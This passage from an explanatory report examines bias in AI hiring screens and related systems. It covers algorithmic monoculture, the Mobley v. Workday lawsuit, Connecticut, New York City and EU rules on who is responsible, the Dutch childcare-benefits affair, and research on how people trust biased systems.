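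The audits of language models suggest a third case, in which biases are moderate and mostly in the same direction. All ten post-trained models in *Monocultural Biases* favoured younger candidates, so replacing one shared model with a mixture of the ten would not remove the disadvantage. Among human employers, by contrast, Kline and colleagues found racial discrimination concentrated in a minority of companies, so Black applicants could do better elsewhere. A shared model could have a smaller average bias than those companies and still leave applicants with fewer employers that treat them equally.

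Hedden and Raghavan also point out that monoculture has an advantage, because investigators can trace a biased outcome to one algorithm more easily than to the interaction of many. This supports the view that models are easier to correct than people.

### Why screening is different from hiring

These rejection rates don't measure unemployment, because the number of jobs is fixed. If employers in the simulation by Kim and colleagues had used more varied models, fewer people would have gone without an interview, but the employers would have filled the same number of jobs. This doesn't affect the pymetrics finding about race or the finding of age bias, because an employer can treat Black applicants unfairly, or discriminate by age, without changing total employment.

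It also leaves open what happens at the screening stage. Suppose that ten firms each have one job, receive the same 100 applications and pass half of them to a recruiter. Ten people get jobs whether or not the firms share a model. But if they do share one, recruiters at all ten firms see the same 50 people and never see the other 50. If the firms screen independently, almost all 100 people get past at least one screen.

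Hedden and Raghavan leave screening out of their analysis. Creel argues, in an unpublished paper they discuss, that people have a chance at a job only if a human considers them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season. In their view, passing a screen often does little or nothing for someone who doesn't get the job. They also study the extreme case, in which an algorithm ranks everyone and makes the hiring decision, because they reason that if this is fairly harmless, milder forms of monoculture probably are too.

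That last step is doubtful. When firms hire from a full ranking, they move down the list as the top applicants take other jobs, so someone in the middle eventually gets an offer. But a firm with a fixed cut-off has no reason to consider applicants below it while it has enough above it. The average pymetrics model passed more than half of a position's applicants, so employers rarely needed to reconsider the rest.

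The recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, chose most fairly when they looked beyond the AI's recommendations. A recruiter who receives only the applications that a model has passed can't correct its mistakes about the applicants it rejected. If every employer screens with the same model, the people it wrongly rejects won't reach a recruiter at any of them.

Critics also worry that a shared algorithm will leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm takes account of new experience and qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also reject the same people each year. For example, if Firm 1 ranks the candidates ABC and Firm 2 ranks them CBA, Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is rejected again.

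A system that ranks people only on features they can't change, so that their efforts make no difference, has been described as a caricature. But pymetrics came close, because it stored applicants' results for 330 days, during which they couldn't improve them by practising or by learning from a rejection. A few months can matter, since repeated rejections may discourage people from applying, and long unemployment makes later interviews less likely.

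Jain and colleagues object to monoculture regardless of how many people succeed. They draw on legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, points people must pass through to reach many opportunities. In one thought experiment, a society gives all its rewards to warriors and selects them with a single test at age sixteen. Even if every child has the same training and the test is fair, people with other talents have no route to a good life, and any flaw in the test affects everyone. On this view, a screening model that controls most jobs in a field is a problem even if it selects the right number of people for good reasons. How serious the problem is depends on how many opportunities the model controls and how strictly employers follow it.

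The fixed-number argument also applies less well outside hiring. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay, so there is no set number of loans. If all banks use the same credit model and it underestimates an applicant's chance of repaying, the loan doesn't necessarily go to someone else, so the shared mistake can reduce the total number of people who get credit.

### How to make rejections less alike

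Results from language models suggest that buying from different vendors is a limited remedy when the vendors train on similar data. Bone and colleagues recommend that companies create their own alignment data, because widely used public datasets may give different models the same bias. Making models differ need not make decisions worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

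Creel prefers some randomness. Suppose ten firms share a model, but each gives every applicant it would reject a 10% chance of passing anyway. The chance that all ten reject such an applicant falls from 100% to 35%. But each firm then has to read a tenth of the applications it would otherwise have ignored, and some applicants will object to a decision made by chance.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one that every employer would use. The combined algorithm could keep the accuracy that comes from independent opinions, and they argue that it can do at least as well as using the algorithms separately, though it may not be practical. Hiring would be more accurate, but employers would still tend to reject the same people. This would help strong candidates who are unlucky with one algorithm, but not people whom most of the algorithms underrate.

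An employer sees only its own decisions, so it cannot detect systemic rejection by itself. A vendor can detect it if the vendor keeps records of the same person's applications to different clients. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such records. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily.

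## Who answers for a biased system, and what bias does to trust

An applicant rejected by a biased screening system could blame several parties. One company trained the base model, a vendor built a product on it, an employer switched the product on and chose a cut-off score, and a recruiter accepted the result. Each can point to something another party did.

Who is responsible for a biased system depends on where its bias persists, which is disputed. If products inherit their bias from pretraining, the developer of the base model is best placed to prevent it. If bias comes from adaptation and use, the vendor and the employer should answer for it. If feedback is the problem, whoever decides which data go back into training should also answer for it. And if models are easy to correct, anyone with the access to test one has little excuse not to.

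Two parties can also cause harm together. A vendor's model may score one group slightly lower than another and still pass the four-fifths rule until an employer chooses a stricter cut-off.

For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. They described their organisations' fairness rules as fragmented and unevenly applied, and several wanted a common outside standard. Nine interviews can't show how widespread the problem is, but they suggest that responsibility can be unclear even inside a single company.

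### Mobley v. Workday

The main US test of a vendor's responsibility is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have indicated his race.

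A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, an average applicant would have roughly a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offer from 100 independent applications. Among millions of applicants, this would still happen to many people, and more often to those who apply for competitive jobs.

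Much of the case depends on what kind of company Workday is, because US law against job discrimination covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. The law firm Proskauer reports that in January 2024 the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency. In July 2024, it accepted that Workday might be an agent, because employers had plausibly delegated their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates to its tools. The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about unequal impact.

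Lin used a spreadsheet to illustrate the difference between a tool and an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable. Workday's position is different if, as Mobley alleges, its software recommends some candidates and rejects others rather than only applying the employer's criteria.

### The age collective

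In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Someone qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

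The ruling did not establish that the software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley had to meet only a low bar. The ruling's immediate effect was to require the parties to notify potential members. Workday had objected that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. Lin answered that an allegation of widespread discrimination is no reason to leave the people affected uninformed.

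The order also addresses where the bias lies. Mobley alleges that one tool learns which candidates an employer disfavours and then recommends fewer people like them. He also alleges that Workday's tools integrate pymetrics, the game-based screening product, and that the algorithms learn only from a company's current employees. Workday replied that any effect would then depend on each employer's workforce, so applicants to different employers could not share a claim. Lin held that the court can decide for all the applicants together how far employers' preferences or Workday's own algorithms drive a disparity, but she left that question for a later stage.

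Applicants who want the court to stop the practice need to show only that they could not compete on equal terms and intend to apply through Workday again, not that they would have got a job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing a screen is of much benefit to someone who doesn't get the job, but for this purpose US law treats the loss of an equal chance as an injury. Claims for money may still depend on each person's qualifications.

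### Why suing as a group matters

Suppose a tool recommends 50% of younger applicants but, because of bias, only 45% of equally qualified older ones. Of every 100 older applicants, it fails to recommend 55, but it would have failed to recommend 50 of them even without the bias. The chance that bias was the reason any one of the 55 was not recommended is only 5 in 55, or about 9%, so hardly any of them could prove their own claim.

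One person's record would not reveal the bias either. Chance alone typically moves the recommendation rate by about five points over 100 applications, as much as the bias does, but by only about 0.4 points over 15,000. If applicants must sue separately, a moderate bias may go unproved even if it affects thousands of people.

### The June 2026 ruling and Workday's reply

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act could not apply to people who lived and sought work outside the state. On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected this argument because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that Workday's liability would not depend on its customers' liability (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).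 Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities it carries out for an employer.

In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the software screens people out through signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She was deciding what the plaintiffs could argue, and they have not yet had to prove any of it.

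On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The table compares the main positions.

| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday |
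|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision? | Employers delegate screening to Workday's tools | Workday is a software vendor that "made none of the decisions"; each employer's recruiters and managers did |
| Where would a bias come from? | Training on employers' existing workforces may reproduce past bias | The tools assess qualifications, not protected traits |
| Is there one practice to judge? | Yes, a recommendation system that applies to all of them | No, three features from two developers, trained on different data and configured by each customer |

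Workday's last point is probably its strongest. As Anthis and colleagues argued, fairness depends on the use and the population, so a feature that is fair at one employer may well be unfair at another. The court's wording left room for this objection. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the court mostly referred to an "AI recommendation system" without defining the term.

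Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, because most applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with the feature on and at those with it off. But according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the case data contain no ages. In 2025, Lin had suggested using graduation years in place of ages to identify whom to notify.

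On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion for class certification and Workday's motion to break up the age collective. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools unlawfully disadvantage anyone, and the company denies that they do. None of the claims is against the developer of a base model.

### Who has to act under current rules

The employer can still be held liable whatever happens to Workday. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says US regulators hold employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. But federal enforcement is weakening. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give less priority to cases about unequal impact, which leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and to states and cities.

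Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, enacted on May 27, 2026, contains one of the clearest rules. Since October 1, 2026, an employer there can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by blaming an automated tool, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. CBIA's *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* adds that the employer may be responsible even if another company's platform produced the output.

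The law also gives companies a reason to test for bias, even though a plaintiff could use the results against them. The court or state agency must consider any evidence of anti-bias testing "or lack of evidence", according to the text quoted in Mondaq's *Connecticut passes legislation regulating the use of AI in employment decisions*. It must also consider how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. An employer therefore takes a risk if it doesn't test, or if it finds a bias and doesn't fix it.

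From October 2027, Connecticut employers must also tell applicants about these tools, including which personal data they analyse. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, individuals can sue over discrimination, but only the attorney general can take action over a missing notice. This could be a weakness, since people who never learn that software assessed them have little reason to suspect it of discrimination.

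New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, so it could miss the kind of bias alleged in the Workday collective action. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and audits that pool data from several employers can hide disparities at one of them.

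In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found 17 among the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

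The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The fines are small for a large employer. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts them at up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, counting each day as a separate violation.

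The European Union's AI Act divides the duties differently. It treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk and places most of the design duties on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must develop them to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loop with suitable countermeasures.

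This rule fits a lending model that updates itself on the loans it approved, but it fits less well when bias returns in other ways, such as when recruiters adopt a model's preferences and apply them in later decisions. Other articles cover part of that gap. Providers must check their training data for bias, especially where earlier outputs influence new data, and employers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

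The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

None of these rules places the main responsibility on the individual reviewer. That seems right, given how often people in the hiring experiments followed biased advice. An employer that blames a recruiter for accepting the software's ranking would be relying on human review, a safeguard that often fails.

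### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

In the Netherlands, a biased risk model contributed to the fall of a government. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used the model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model learned from past claims that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and gave each new claim a risk score. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that not being Dutch raised an applicant's score. An official reviewed the claims with the highest scores, but was not told why the model had picked them.

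The consequences were ruinous for many families. The tax administration often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, such as a missing signature, and wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. In 2022, the government acknowledged institutional racism in the administration.

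The model was only one of the causes. Strict repayment rules, which the courts upheld for years, put people who came under suspicion into debt, and officials also singled people out without using the model. But the model influenced whose claims they examined, and so who was exposed to those rules. Trust in Dutch politics fell over the following years, though the pandemic and other crises make it impossible to say how much of the fall the affair caused.

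The affair shows that blaming a model does little to protect an institution once the harm is public. The tax administration ran the model, reviewed the claims and collected the money, so there was no separate vendor or customer to share the blame. The damage also reached ministers and courts that had never used the software.

### What people do when they learn of a bias

In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. But in the more recent experiments by Wilson and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute, doubting the AI did not reliably protect people from its bias, and warnings helped only partly.

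Whether people resist bias may depend on whether they can see it in the case in front of them. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl tested this in 2024 by having people predict occupations from short biographies, with help from an AI that highlighted the words behind each recommendation. People overruled more of the AI's stereotyped recommendations when the highlighted words were clearly gendered and irrelevant to the job, but tended to accept stereotyped mistakes when the words looked relevant. The highlighting didn't help people tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case.

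A biased system may earn more trust than it deserves if its explanations seem plausible. Readers have an obvious reason to doubt a prediction based on the word "she", but they may accept one based on "caring" because the word looks like evidence about someone's work, even if the model has learned to treat it as a sign of gender.

In a 2020 experiment, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told people about an algorithm that made decisions about them. People rated it as less fair when they learned that it was very biased against some groups, but whether it had decided in their favour affected their ratings more. If this holds for real systems, the people a biased system favours may keep supporting it after its bias is known.

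People also seem to forgive organisations more easily when software is to blame. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues reported in 2023 on eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. Under Connecticut's rule, a company can't use the software as an excuse in court, but the rule can't change how customers and applicants react.

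### Whether disadvantaged groups trust these systems less

Groups that have reason to expect discrimination from software may have as much reason to expect it from people. In 2021, Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich asked Black Americans about skin cancer screening by an AI or a doctor. Those with little mistrust of the medical system trusted the doctor more, while those with a lot of mistrust saw the two as about equally trustworthy. Improving the AI alone might not reduce this mistrust, because it did not come from anything the AI had done.

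Surveys show a similar mixture of worry and hope. In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that 55% of US adults were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. But in a 2023 Pew survey on hiring, 53% of those who considered racial bias in hiring a problem thought that more use of AI would reduce it, while 13% thought it would make the problem worse. These are opinions about AI in general. There is much less evidence on how people react after learning that a particular system has disadvantaged them.

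Trust, meaning a person's willingness to rely on a system, is a poor guide to whether the system is trustworthy, which depends on how it treats people. Hospitals relied on the biased health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied because ordinary use gave doctors little reason to doubt it. Conversely, someone who distrusts all hiring software may avoid a fair tool and end up with a more biased recruiter.

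In hiring, the people who trust the software are usually not the people it may harm. A recruiter who finds good candidates with a tool will keep using it, and never sees how those it rejected would have done. Applicants may distrust the tool but rarely get to choose whether it is used. In Pew's 2023 survey, 66% of US adults said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet according to figures Sellers cites, more than 80% of US employers and virtually all Fortune 500 companies use some form of AI screening, so an applicant who acted on that preference would have few large employers to apply to.
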